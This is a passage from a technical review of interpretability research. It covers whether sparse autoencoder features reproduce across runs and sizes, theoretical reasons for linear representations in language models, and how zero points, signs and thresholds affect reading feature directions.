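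**General features that disappear should return.** As SAEs grew, an entry for text beginning with "a" became less complete and then recovered. It was active on 96% of the examples beginning with "ab" in the SAE with 512 entries, 24% in the one with 2,048, and 95% in the one with 131,072.

The first two results are hard to attribute to chance, because random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions almost never have a cosine of 0.7. But a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees. An equal mixture of two orthogonal atoms has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it would count as a match for either. The tests therefore show that SAEs repeatedly find similar regions of the space, but not that they find the same atoms. Principal components are also a weak baseline, because a small change in the data can rotate two components within their plane if the data vary almost equally along both.

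### SAEs that differ only in their random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, reported a much less encouraging result. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They matched the entries of the two SAEs one to one, and counted a match as shared only if the two encoder vectors had a cosine of at least 0.7 and the two decoder vectors did too. The share was 42% for SAEs with about 32,000 entries trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the entries in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

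A language model could often describe the entries without a counterpart well enough to predict which texts would activate them, so these entries were not all noise, though entries that more SAEs shared were easier to describe on average. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the space rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

These figures do not directly contradict the 70% that Peng and colleagues found. The 70% is for a small dictionary whose entries could each match any of up to 131,072 candidates, and Peng and colleagues did not require the encoder vectors to agree. Paulo and Belrose found that the shared fraction falls as SAEs get larger, which is consistent with the recovery principle. If a dictionary four times as large recovers twice as many atoms, those atoms make up half as large a share of its entries.

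Some of the instability comes from training on too little data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, the share of dictionary entries that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. The reconstructions became close to the reference's with far less data than the features did.

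Agreement between SAEs also depends on the training method. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty agreed more than SAEs that keep only the k largest activations. For the latter, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used six simple statistics of a single training run to predict which dictionary entries would reappear in other runs, so the instability is at least not spread evenly over the dictionary.

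When an entry fails to reappear, the second SAE may have missed that part of the space or divided it up differently. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Ghosh et al., 2026) reports that unstable entries contribute little to the reconstruction and cluster in subspaces that do reappear. For example, one SAE might cover a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Both have found the plane, but the data give no strong reason to prefer either pair, so sparsity can't be used to choose between them.

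Better agreement between SAEs would not prove that their entries are the model's features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats agreement between runs as a prerequisite, since nobody has a true list of features to compare with. Principal components meet this prerequisite, because computing them twice from the same data normally gives the same directions, but few researchers would call those directions the model's features.

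### Features that split

The other main objection is that the entries change with the size of the dictionary. In 2023, an Anthropic team found that an entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into three in a larger SAE, including one for letters and one for digits. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested whether any dictionary size gives a list that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts.

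The first experiment moved entries from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Of the 1,536 entries in one SAE for GPT-2 Small, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 entries. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure". Adding such entries to the smaller SAE generally improved its reconstructions, so its original set of entries was incomplete.

Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of an SAE with 49,152 entries, to see whether those vectors were sums of a few simpler ones. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, German, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. On average the second SAE used four parts per entry and accounted for 55% of the variance. Its parts resembled the entries of small SAEs trained directly on GPT-2. They concluded that no single size gives the right list and that researchers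 should choose a size to suit their task.

Peng and colleagues explain splitting with what they call molecules, entries that mix several atoms because the SAE lacks room for each one. In their example, the atoms are "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one entry, the SAE learns roughly "pet". With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no entry is active for all pets. With three, it can learn all the atoms separately. Training also favors merging atoms when the SAE may use too few entries per text. This can also cause absorption, the loss of kittens from the "cat" entry described earlier.

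This fits the experiment by Leask and colleagues well. Their GPT-2 SAEs grew from 768 to 98,304 entries, while the average number of active entries per token rose only from 35 to 44. When Peng and colleagues let their smaller SAEs use as many entries per text as the largest ones, the "a" entry was no longer temporarily lost.

But the explanation is also difficult to refute. If features split, a defender can say that K was too small or the dictionary not yet large enough, and nobody knows the correct K for a real model. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that choosing K is an open practical problem. One of their proposals, taken from earlier work, is to look for the setting at which learned directions overlap least. Between their SAEs with about 32,000 and 131,000 entries, the median cosine between directions for two-letter beginnings such as "ap" and "ad" fell from 0.144 to 0.008. The theory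 predicts this drop if molecules are breaking up into atoms. However, it would be circular to choose K by minimising overlap and then count the low overlap as evidence.

Breaking entries into parts doesn't settle which ones are the atoms either. Leask and colleagues wrote the entries of a large SAE as sums of simpler ones like those in small SAEs. Peng and colleagues did the reverse, writing an entry from their SAE with 4,096 entries as a sum of entries from the SAE with 131,072. The entry they broke down was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. They used the largest SAE's entries as stand-ins for the atoms, which assumes that the largest SAE is closest to the truth.

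The postulate requires an exact sum for every text, which is stronger than anything these experiments test, and real SAEs always leave an error. In Leask and colleagues' series, making the dictionary 128 times larger reduced the squared error by 58%. The remaining error could come from rare atoms that are still missing, which would fit the theory, or from parts of the activation that are not sparse sums at all. Peng and colleagues argue that groups of atoms can also reproduce curved structures. Their evidence comes only from embedding models, and they name the residual stream, where most work on features takes place, as an obvious next test.

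## Reasons to expect a network to store its variables as directions

Peng and colleagues postulate that activations are sums of feature directions. Other researchers have looked at how networks compute and how they are trained for reasons to expect this. Elhage and colleagues consider linear representations the natural format for a neural network because most of its calculations are linear.

### Reading with dot products

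Every neuron first takes the dot product of its input and its weights. If French text adds (0.8, 0.6) to the activations, a neuron with those weights can respond to French in one step, and other neurons can read the same direction with positive or negative weights. But in the Othello example, a disc is black when the two readings r and t have the same sign, which no single neuron can detect. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that a network could store a variable nonlinearly and recover it over several layers, but they expect this to be inefficient.

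Later components can still read colour when it is stored nonlinearly. An MLP combines the outputs of many neurons, so a single MLP can use the pair ReLU(r + t) and ReLU(−r − t) to add a "black" vector to the residual stream. Attention modules can also read products such as r × t, which is 1 for black discs and −1 for white ones, because they compare two vectors that both depend on activations. A network that stores colour nonlinearly therefore needs some extra neurons or an attention head to read it. This is a reason to expect linear storage mainly for variables that many later components use.

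The next layer just has to read a variable correctly, so this is a reason to expect only linear accessibility. For example, the earlier four-neuron code for colour and shape makes "red" linearly accessible without representing colour linearly.

Elhage and colleagues also argue from generalisation, and this argument does favour linear representation. Suppose a network learns to react to red, but its training data contain only squares. With one neuron per combination, training changes the weights on the neurons for red and green squares, and the network learns nothing about red circles. If red instead adds the same vector to every shape, the reaction carries over to red circles. This helps only in tasks where the network should treat red squares and red circles alike. The argument also shows only why a linear representation would be useful, not that training finds one.

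### Writing by addition

In a transformer, each component adds its output to the residual stream. Many MLPs normalise only their input, so their output is also a sum, in which each neuron contributes its output times a fixed vector. Elhage and colleagues point out that a neuron's output naturally rises as its input matches its weights better. The MLP's output therefore has the same form as the definition of a linear representation, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + ….

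But a linear representation requires a sum over features, and addition guarantees only a sum over components. The x's in this sum are the outputs of neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. A network can also add a nonlinear code to the residual stream, such as the four-neuron code, using a separate fixed vector for each neuron.

John Hewitt, who co-wrote the paper on control tasks, raises a broader objection in a note titled *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. He sets aside the linear representation hypothesis and asks what the residual stream is supposed to be linear in. A late activation is the sum of everything earlier components have added, so it is linear in those contributions. But researchers who steer a model need to know that adding a vector v at one layer will have a predictable effect on later layers. The sum does not guarantee this, because every later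 component receives a changed input and computes a new contribution from it.

Suppose the activation is (1, 0) and a later MLP adds ReLU(x − 2) to the second number, where x is the first number. If you add the steering vector (1, 0), the activation becomes (2, 0), the MLP adds nothing, and the final change is (1, 0). If you double the steering vector to (2, 0), the activation becomes (3, 0) and the MLP adds 1, giving (3, 1). The final change is now (2, 1), which points in a different direction from (1, 0).

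Hewitt then shows that even in a network without residual connections, a layer's activation is a weighted sum of all earlier outputs, with weight 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest. So if a sum of this kind made transformers linear in a useful sense, it would do the same for every other neural network.

He also answers two common replies:

- **Components read linearly.** An MLP does start with a linear step, but the nonlinear step that follows allows it to approximate complicated functions. One could still say that it ignores anything its first weights cannot detect, but with enough neurons there may be no such thing.
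- **Components write linearly.** Hewitt describes an MLP that normalises its output, so even the contributions of its own neurons do not simply add up. This reply depends on the model's design. Where the MLP normalises only its input, the neurons' contributions do add up, which Hewitt would find "mildly interesting", since they still depend nonlinearly on the input.

Hewitt accepts that adding vectors often works. He suggests that residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions that use information additively, in which case steering would work approximately. He concludes that researchers should judge steering vectors and similar methods by their results and stop citing the architecture as justification.

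The objection is strong against that use of the architecture but weaker against linear representation at a single layer, which concerns how feature values determine that layer's activation, not what later layers do with it. The residual stream is compatible with a linear representation, but it is equally compatible with the four-neuron code.

### What the softmax makes linear

The last step of a language model is linear in a more useful way. The softmax function takes the scores described earlier, λ · γ(y) for final activation λ and next word y, and turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. It follows that

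log [p(queen) / p(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

If this dot product is 0.7, "queen" is about twice as likely as "king". The logarithm of the odds between any two words can therefore be read linearly from the final activation, however the network was trained. Hewitt calls this the kind of linearity that researchers can take for granted.

For a concept such as gender to have one direction, different pairs of words must also differ along that same direction. Park and colleagues call a concept linearly represented in the output space if the differences for all its pairs are positive multiples of one vector g. Suppose γ(queen) − γ(king) = 2g and γ(woman) − γ(man) = 3g. The log-odds are then 2(λ · g) and 3(λ · g), so λ · g determines both. Park and colleagues prove that this property connects to linear probes and, through the causal inner product described earlier, to steering vectors. They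 also found that the differences for matching pairs in LLaMA-2 were more parallel than those for random pairs. But the proofs assume a shared direction, so they do not explain why a model would have one. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that the reliance on word pairs also excludes truthfulness. In addition, a given pair can differ in several concepts at once.

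In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) try to derive the shared direction from training. In their model of language, each next word corresponds to one combination of yes-or-no concepts. A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. Training uses the usual cross-entropy loss, which penalises a model for giving the actual next word a low probability.

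Their first result covers contexts that leave gender open. Suppose the odds of female to male are 1 to 3 in all of these contexts, whatever the other concepts are. The log-odds are then −1.1 for both "queen" against "king" and "woman" against "man". If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the corresponding differences between unembedding vectors, the activation λ of every such context satisfies λ · Δ₁ = λ · Δ₂ = −1.1, so λ · (Δ₁ − Δ₂) = 0. The two differences therefore have the same projection onto the subspace that these activations span.

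The condition holds if concepts vary independently, but Jiang and colleagues consider it too strict for real language, where the odds of female to male depend on the profession, the period and other factors. The theorem also gives no information about the direction of the two differences when the odds are even, because the log-odds are then 0 and neither difference has a component in that subspace.

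Their second result covers contexts that fix the concept, and it relies on gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce the loss. A context that fixes gender as female should give words for males a probability close to zero. Suppose the activation is (2, 1) when the context fixes "female" and (−2, 1) when it fixes "male". For every pair of words, the difference Δ needs a large positive dot product with (2, 1) and a large negative one with (−2, 1). Many vectors satisfy this, such as (10, 5) or (10, −5). But gradient descent keeps lengthening Δ, and Δ's direction approaches the one that separates the two contexts by the widest margin, which is (1, 0) here. Since the two contexts are the same for every pair, all the differences approach the same direction. If the activations are trained too, from a suitable starting point, the difference between the two contexts'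 activations also aligns with that direction.

These proofs simplify a great deal. The second covers only a small part of the full training problem, and instead of layers, the model has a separate vector for each context that training can adjust freely. Jiang and colleagues therefore checked the idea in simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen dependencies between them. After training on all combinations, the differences for the same concept had an average cosine of at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2 7B, they compared activations for the same sentences in two languages. The average difference between French and Spanish matched the word-level differences for related concepts better than those for unrelated ones, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations.

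Even a cosine of 1 would not establish linear representation as Elhage and colleagues define it. Their definition requires a feature to add the same vector whatever else is present, but parallel vectors can have different lengths, like 2g and 3g. The results of Jiang and colleagues support a shared direction, which is one part of composition as addition.

### Proofs about the last layer, evidence from the middle

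*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that certain changes of coordinates leave a model's output probabilities the same. Parallel differences between unembedding vectors remain parallel under these changes. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes a related theorem that, under certain conditions, linear properties of this kind hold in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them. This makes linear structure in the last layer less likely to be an accident of one training run. The argument does not extend to earlier layers, which can differ between models with identical outputs.

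Experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in those earlier layers. Lee and colleagues cite a study of a 28-layer model in which probes and steering vectors for hallucination, persuasion, refusal and other behaviours worked best at layer 15. Probes for the time and place of events and landmarks stop improving about halfway through the network. In the survey's list of counterexamples, nonlinear representations appear most often in the last layer, where the proofs lead us to expect linear ones. Lee and colleagues call this mismatch an open problem.

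Part of the explanation may be that the softmax derivations concern properties of the next word, such as whether it is "king" or "queen", while most of the experiments concern properties of the text so far, such as its sentiment. By the last layer, sentiment matters only to the extent that it affects the next word, so a probe for it could become less accurate there without contradicting the theory. But then the theory doesn't explain the structure in the middle layers. Linear structure in the last layer doesn't imply linear structure in earlier ones, because an MLP can turn a nonlinear code into a linear one, as in the example of the black discs.

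### How often two names occur together

Dot products, residual connections and the softmax are the same for every fact a model learns, so they cannot explain why some facts have a linear form and others do not. Merullo and colleagues looked for the explanation in the training data, in a 2025 study that Lee and colleagues discuss. They used relations between a subject and an object, such as a country and its capital. For each relation, they estimated a matrix W and a constant vector b such that

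W × (activation for the subject in a middle layer) + b ≈ activation for the object in the last layer.

They then used W in reverse to calculate what to add to the activation for "France" so that the model would output "Rome" instead of "Paris". Their main score, causality, measures how often such edits make the model favour the new answer. They took an average above 0.9 to indicate near-perfect linearity.

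Merullo and colleagues tested the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, whose training data are public and can be put back into their original order. They counted how often each subject and object had appeared in the same training sequence by different points in training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. For GPT-J, they estimated these counts from whole documents.

| Model | Average co-occurrences per relation above which mean causality exceeded 0.9 |
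|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,447 |

In the OLMo models, causality correlated more strongly with how often the subject and object appeared together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Relations above the threshold had high scores even early in training, so the number of co-occurrences seems to matter more than the length of training. The thresholds are averages over whole relations, so an individual fact does not necessarily become linear at its 1,998th appearance. The larger models had lower thresholds, but Merullo and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions about size from three models.

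Models can also give correct answers about facts that lack this linear form. Given five examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the causality score was only 44%. The stars and their constellations had appeared together about 21 times on average.

The study does not prove that frequent co-occurrence causes linear structure. Common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways, for example by being more regular. Researchers could separate these explanations by training models on data that vary how often the same relation appears.

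A high score means that information about the object is linearly accessible in the subject's activation and that changing it can change the answer, but not that the activation is a sum of one fixed vector per fact.

### No argument for one dimension

None of these arguments is a reason to expect each variable to occupy a single dimension. A neuron can read a variable that occupies a plane as easily as one along a line, and a layer can add any vector in that plane to the residual stream. The matrix W in Merullo and colleagues' study can use many dimensions of the subject's activation at once.

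Jiang and colleagues come closest to an argument for one dimension, but they assume concepts with only two values. If a concept has three values, such as French, German and Spanish, the differences between them can span a plane even if each difference is the same in every context. They suggest that abstract concepts may need more than one dimension, which could explain the low cosines in LLaMA-2. Yao and colleagues likewise treat the number of dimensions as a separate part of the claim, because an invertible linear map turns lines into lines and planes into planes. Any argument for one dimension would have to rest on the variable itself, for instance on its being a single quantity that can only increase or decrease.

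## The origin, the sign and the threshold that a direction leaves open

A direction does not completely describe a variable, even one that needs only one dimension. Suppose activations for texts about cats lie further along (1, 0) than other activations do. To detect or remove "cat", a researcher also has to know which value along that direction means "no cat", whether values below it mean anything, and how high a value must be to count as "cat".

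### Where "absent" lies

Suppose the activation is (5, 1) or (5, 3) for texts without a cat and (7, 1) or (7, 3) for texts with one, with all four equally common. The reading along (1, 0) is then 5 when the feature is absent and 7 when it is present.

To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers often remove it and see whether the output changes. The simplest method, zero ablation, projects out the direction, which sets the reading to 0. Here it turns (7, 1) into (0, 1). A text without a cat has a reading of 5, so zero ablation lowers the reading by 7 when lowering it by 2 would remove the cat. If the output changes, the cause could be the missing cat or an activation unlike any the model normally produces. Setting the reading to 5 instead turns (7, 1) into (5, 1), which matches a text without a cat, and leaves (5, 1) unchanged.

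Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, trace the problem to an ambiguity in the word "direction". It can refer to a linear function of the activation, which has no constant term, or to an affine function, which may have one. The linear version assumes that the zero vector means "absent". Marshall and colleagues see no justification for this, since most behaviours are normally present to some degree and activations often lie far from zero. In their affine version, the researcher chooses a reference point v₀ and measures the feature along a vector r as

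α = r · (a − v₀) / ‖r‖².

If v₀ is the mean activation without a cat, (5, 2), and r is the difference in means, (2, 0), then α is 0 for every text without a cat and 1 for every text with one.

The difference in means does not depend on the origin. If the model added (10, 0) to every activation, both means would move by (10, 0) and their difference would stay the same. Yao and colleagues point out that changing a probe's constant can also offset the shift. The probe that subtracts 6 from the first number would subtract 16 instead. But the cosine between two activations does depend on the origin. For (5, 1) and (7, 3), it is 0.98 when measured from (0, 0) and −1 when measured from the overall mean, (6, 2).

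Projecting a difference in means out of an activation requires deciding where the feature counts as "absent", but adding it to the activation doesn't. Yao and colleagues discuss a study of refusal that both added and projected out the same vector, and reported both results as evidence for a single direction. They object that the vector's length affects only the addition, while the choice of origin affects only the projection.

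### Erasing information and simulating absence

If the aim is only to hide a feature from linear classifiers, the edit can set its reading to any constant. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023), mentioned earlier, proves that for any convex loss, including cross-entropy, linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the activations have the same mean in every group. An affine edit replaces a with Pa + b, and only the matrix P affects whether the means become equal, so the constant b can be anything.

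*LEACE* chooses the b that changes the activations least, which centres the edit on the overall mean. In the cat example, this sets every reading to 6, an edit also called mean ablation.

| New reading for every text | Average squared change | Meaning of the new reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | Far below absence |
| 5 | 2 | Absence |
| 6 | 1 | Halfway between absence and presence |

All three edits erase the information equally well. The smallest is sensible for hiding someone's gender from a classifier, but less suitable for finding out what a model would write if the cat feature were absent, because it leaves that feature at half strength in every text.

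In general, the method subtracts the overall mean, whitens the activations, takes the part that correlates with the label, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result from the original activation. This usually moves activations at a slant rather than at right angles to the remaining space. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that ordinary projection gives the same result if the activations have zero mean and equal variance in all directions.

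A linear reading can still carry information about a feature when its average is the same with and without that feature. Suppose texts without a cat always give a reading of 6, while three quarters of the cat texts give 5 and the rest give 9. Both groups average 6, but if we pair one text from each group, the cat text has the lower reading 75% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a measure based on ranking, such as AUROC, can still detect this difference.

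### Biases and the zero point of an SAE

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually have a movable origin. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe an activation as a constant vector b_d plus a sum of dictionary directions, and compute the dictionary entries' values as

z = ReLU(W(a − b_d) + b_e).

The decoder bias b_d moves the zero point of all entries together. The encoder bias b_e contains one number per entry, which sets the threshold a reading must exceed for that entry to become active.

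Chris Olah's two conditions for linear representation need a similar constant. In a footnote to his Anthropic note, he adds that a bias can shift the zero point for all features. Suppose the bias is (5, 1) and "cat" adds (2, 0) at intensity 1. The activations for "cat" at intensities 1 and 2 are then (7, 1) and (9, 1), which point in different directions from the zero vector. Measured from (5, 1), they are (2, 0) and (4, 0), so doubling the intensity doubles the vector.

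Some researchers also subtract the mean from the activations before training. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, trains an SAE with a decoder bias on mean-centred activations. After centring, a reading of zero means that the feature is at its average level, not that it is absent. In the cat example, texts without a cat have a reading of −1 if half of all texts have a cat, but −0.2 if a tenth do.

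The data cannot always determine the right zero point. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) note in *AbsTopK* that an SAE's bias can be rewritten as an extra dictionary entry whose value is always 1. If every text in a dataset is in English, the contribution of "English" could be part of the bias or a feature that is always present, and only texts in other languages could distinguish the two.

Overlapping features cause a further difficulty, because the reading along a feature's direction can vary even when the feature is absent. In the earlier example with "cat" and "happy", texts without a cat have a reading of 0 or 0.6 along (1, 0), depending on whether they are happy. Resetting all these readings to their average, 0.12, would change texts that never mentioned a cat. It is better to measure "cat" with the probe vector (1, −0.75) and subtract that many units of (1, 0).

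A description of a feature has to include what the activation looks like when the feature is absent, because that is a fact about the model and the texts. Labelling that point 0 is a choice of measuring scale. Researchers can use different zero points for different purposes, provided they don't assume without checking that the zero vector means absence. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) uses two. To measure an entry's effect on the model's output, it sets the activation along the entry's direction to the decoder bias's value along that direction. To remove a whole subspace before training a new SAE, it sets the activation in that subspace to zero, which is harmless because the new SAE's bias can absorb any constant.

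### Lines, rays and opposed rays

Once the zero point is fixed, a one-dimensional feature may still use the line through it in three ways:

- **A line.** One variable runs through both sides, like a temperature scale through zero.
- **A ray.** The feature occupies one side, from absent to strongly present, and the other side has no meaning.
- **Two opposed rays.** Each side belongs to a different feature, and the two need not be related.

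Definitions of a feature differ on whether its value can be negative. Garg and colleagues allow values between −1 and 1, while Peng and colleagues allow only zero and positive values.

The opposite of positive sentiment could be negative sentiment or no sentiment at all. Suppose a model represents sentiment on one line, with a rave review at (1, 0), a train timetable at (0, 0) and a furious complaint at (−1, 0). A review that praises the acting and condemns the plot would add up to (0, 0), the same as the timetable. If the model instead uses two rays, one along (1, 0) for praise and one along (0, 1) for condemnation, the mixed review adds up to (1, 1) and remains distinct from the timetable.

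A researcher can tell these cases apart by comparing two differences in means. If sentiment lies on a single line, the positive mean minus the neutral mean is (1, 0) and the positive mean minus the negative mean is (2, 0), which point the same way. If it lies on two perpendicular rays, the differences are (1, 0) and (1, −1), and the cosine between them is 0.71. A study that collects only positive and negative reviews will find a single direction in both cases, so it cannot show that sentiment is two-sided.

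Whether a feature is a line or a ray also matters for steering. Subtracting (1, 0) from the timetable's activation gives (−1, 0). That is the activation of a complaint if sentiment lies on a line, but if praise is a ray, the model may never have produced an activation like it.

A line and a pair of opposed rays are harder to tell apart because they can produce identical activations. They differ in what their two ends mean. In the tiny networks Elhage and colleagues studied, opposite ends represented unrelated artificial features that rarely occurred together. Someone who mistook such a pair for a single variable would look for a contrast between the features that does not exist.

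### Why an SAE uses two entries for one line

Most SAEs allow only zero or positive values in their code. If activations lie at both 3d and −3d, an entry with direction d can rebuild the first but not the second. The SAE needs another entry with direction −d, and at most one of the two has to be active on any text.

Sun and colleagues found many such pairs in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2. They looked at dense entries, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. To find the entry most nearly opposite to each one, they multiplied the cosine between the two encoder vectors by the cosine between the two decoder vectors, and took the highest product as the score. Most entries active on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, where 1 means an exactly opposite pair. When they removed the subspace of the dense entries from the activations and trained a new SAE, it learned almost no dense entries.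 The pairs therefore reflect something in the activations rather than just an accident of training.

The use of two entries nevertheless results from the method. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, calls the ban on negative values "a common but non-essential choice". He explains the pairs of entries with a model in which all the data lie along one line, and the pairs disappear when the code may include negative values.

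The two ends of a pair can also change their meaning from text to text. One pair in Gemma distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one end or the other and asked a language model which end's examples the output resembled. For the pairs that steering affected most reliably, the answer was "unclear" in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same passage, and in 53% to 80% when they came from elsewhere. Sun and colleagues suggest that such directions track which topic is currently active, which would mean that "positive" and "negative" have no fixed content here, though they cannot rule out a general meaning that is hard to interpret.

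Ignoring the sign can produce false matches. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compares SAE entries with features known in advance. One entry had a cosine close to 1 with one feature and close to −1 with another, so it matched both if the sign was ignored. It was active on every example of the first feature and on none of the second, so switching it off had no specific effect on the second. Across two SAEs, five such pairs accounted for every feature that seemed to have been found but had no causal effect.

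### Codes that allow negative values

Zhu and colleagues regard the ban on negative values as a flaw, because it splits concepts such as male and female into separate entries. Their alternative, AbsTopK, keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs. For the readings 3, −5, 1 and 2 with k = 2, an ordinary TopK SAE keeps 3 and 2, while AbsTopK keeps −5 and 3. In their main illustration, one entry is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

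They tested the method on four language models, the largest with 4 billion parameters. AbsTopK had lower reconstruction errors at most levels of sparsity. They also used it to steer two of the models towards refusing harmful requests. AbsTopK scored 0.4 to 3.1 points higher than TopK on refusal and 0.7 to 2.5 points higher on a test of general knowledge, where steering tends to lower scores.

Lower error does not show that the model's own features are two-sided. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* notes that signed values effectively double the dictionary's capacity, since one entry can replace two. It found 30% to 40% lower error with AbsTopK on some kinds of synthetic data, but AbsTopK was worse than TopK on activations from a language model and a vision model. The paper suggests that differences in training may explain the conflict with the results of Zhu and colleagues.

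A signed SAE can merge two unrelated features into a single entry with two meanings if they lie on opposed rays. An SAE without negative values gives them separate entries, and a researcher can still join two entries later if their meanings turn out to be opposites. An SAE without negative values therefore seems the safer default for finding out what the two ends of a line mean.

Whether a feature has a meaningful negative side depends on the model, and the sign restriction in an SAE is not evidence either way. To find out, a researcher has to examine texts from both sides and from the middle, and check whether steering past zero produces the supposed opposite.

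### How the cut-off arises

A reading along a direction is a number, so saying that a feature is "present" requires a cut-off. SAEs apply one in several ways. With a cut-off of 2, the version of ReLU that Zhu and colleagues analyse subtracts 2 and replaces negative results with zero, so readings of 1, 2.5 and 4 become 0, 0.5 and 2. JumpReLU sets readings below the cut-off to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, giving 0, 2.5 and 4. TopK has no fixed cut-off and keeps the k largest readings for each token, so a reading of 2.5 can be kept in one text and set to zero in another.

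Zhu and colleagues derive these rules from different penalties. For JumpReLU, suppose the loss is λ for every active entry plus half the squared error from whatever the SAE leaves out. Dropping a reading u adds u²/2 to the loss and keeping it adds λ, so keeping it lowers the loss only if u is above √(2λ). This threshold is 2 when λ = 2 and 4 when λ = 8. It therefore depends on how much sparsity the researcher wants, even if the model and the concept stay the same. In practice, SAEs often learn a separate threshold for each entry, but training still pushes them to be sparse.

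Useful information can lie below the threshold. Some of the entries that Sun and colleagues studied track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. To measure this, they used the activation's full projection onto each entry's decoder vector instead of the entry's JumpReLU value, because they expected the direction to encode the token's position whether or not the entry passed its threshold.

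### Weak activations

Bricken and colleagues examined an SAE entry for Arabic script in a one-layer language model. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of those on which the entry is active. That share rises to 98% when the entry's value is above 5 and falls to 25% when the entry is barely active. Since 25% is still almost 200 times the base rate, a weak activation is evidence of Arabic, even though most tokens that weakly activate the entry are not Arabic.

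They also checked whether this pattern is general. They divided each entry's range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals. One of them then rated 412 intervals from 162 entries and neurons on how well their examples fitted an overall interpretation, without knowing whether each interval came from an SAE entry or a neuron. Examples in higher intervals fitted the interpretations better than those in lower ones.

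One explanation from Bricken and colleagues is that the learned direction lies at a slight angle to the right one. Suppose "cat" contributes at most 3 units of (1, 0), "dog" contributes at most 3 units of (0, 1), and the SAE's direction for "cat" is (0.98, 0.2). A strong cat text then produces a reading of 2.94, while a strong dog text produces only 0.6, the same as a weak cat text. The top examples would all be about cats even though the direction is slightly wrong. Small overlaps with many other features would have a similar effect.

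Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tried to avoid the problem by restricting every value to 0 or 1. This removed the weak values and made the entries easier to interpret, but entries still mixed meanings and the reconstruction error increased. The restriction also produced more uninterpretable entries that were active extremely often, and after adjusting for frequency, ordinary SAEs scored slightly better.

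*From What to How* (2025) compares different entries instead of different strengths of one entry. It finds that in the image and text model CLIP, entries with higher top activations tend to have clearer meanings. An entry's highest values may therefore help predict whether it is interpretable at all.

### Missed cases and false alarms

Anthropic's researchers describe a detector by its specificity and sensitivity. Specificity is the chance that the concept is present when the detector is active, which statisticians usually call precision. Sensitivity is the chance that the detector is active when the concept is present. Raising the cut-off normally improves specificity and either lowers sensitivity or leaves it the same.

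Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are about cats, and a researcher tries three cut-offs on the same reading. The last column gives the F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low.

| Cut-off | Cats found | Cats missed | False alarms | Specificity | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 5 | 60 | 61% | 95% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 89% | 80% | 0.84 |
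| 5 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100% | 40% | 0.57 |

The direction is the same in every row. A cut-off of 1 would suit someone who wants to catch every case and can check the false alarms by hand, while 5 would suit someone collecting clear examples. The F1 score is highest at 3, but only because it gives precision and recall equal weight.

Peng and colleagues define when a feature is present separately from the threshold used to detect it. In their theory, an atomic feature is present whenever its value is above zero. To test whether an SAE entry has recovered that feature, they allow any threshold on the entry's value and check whether some threshold gives a high enough F1 score.

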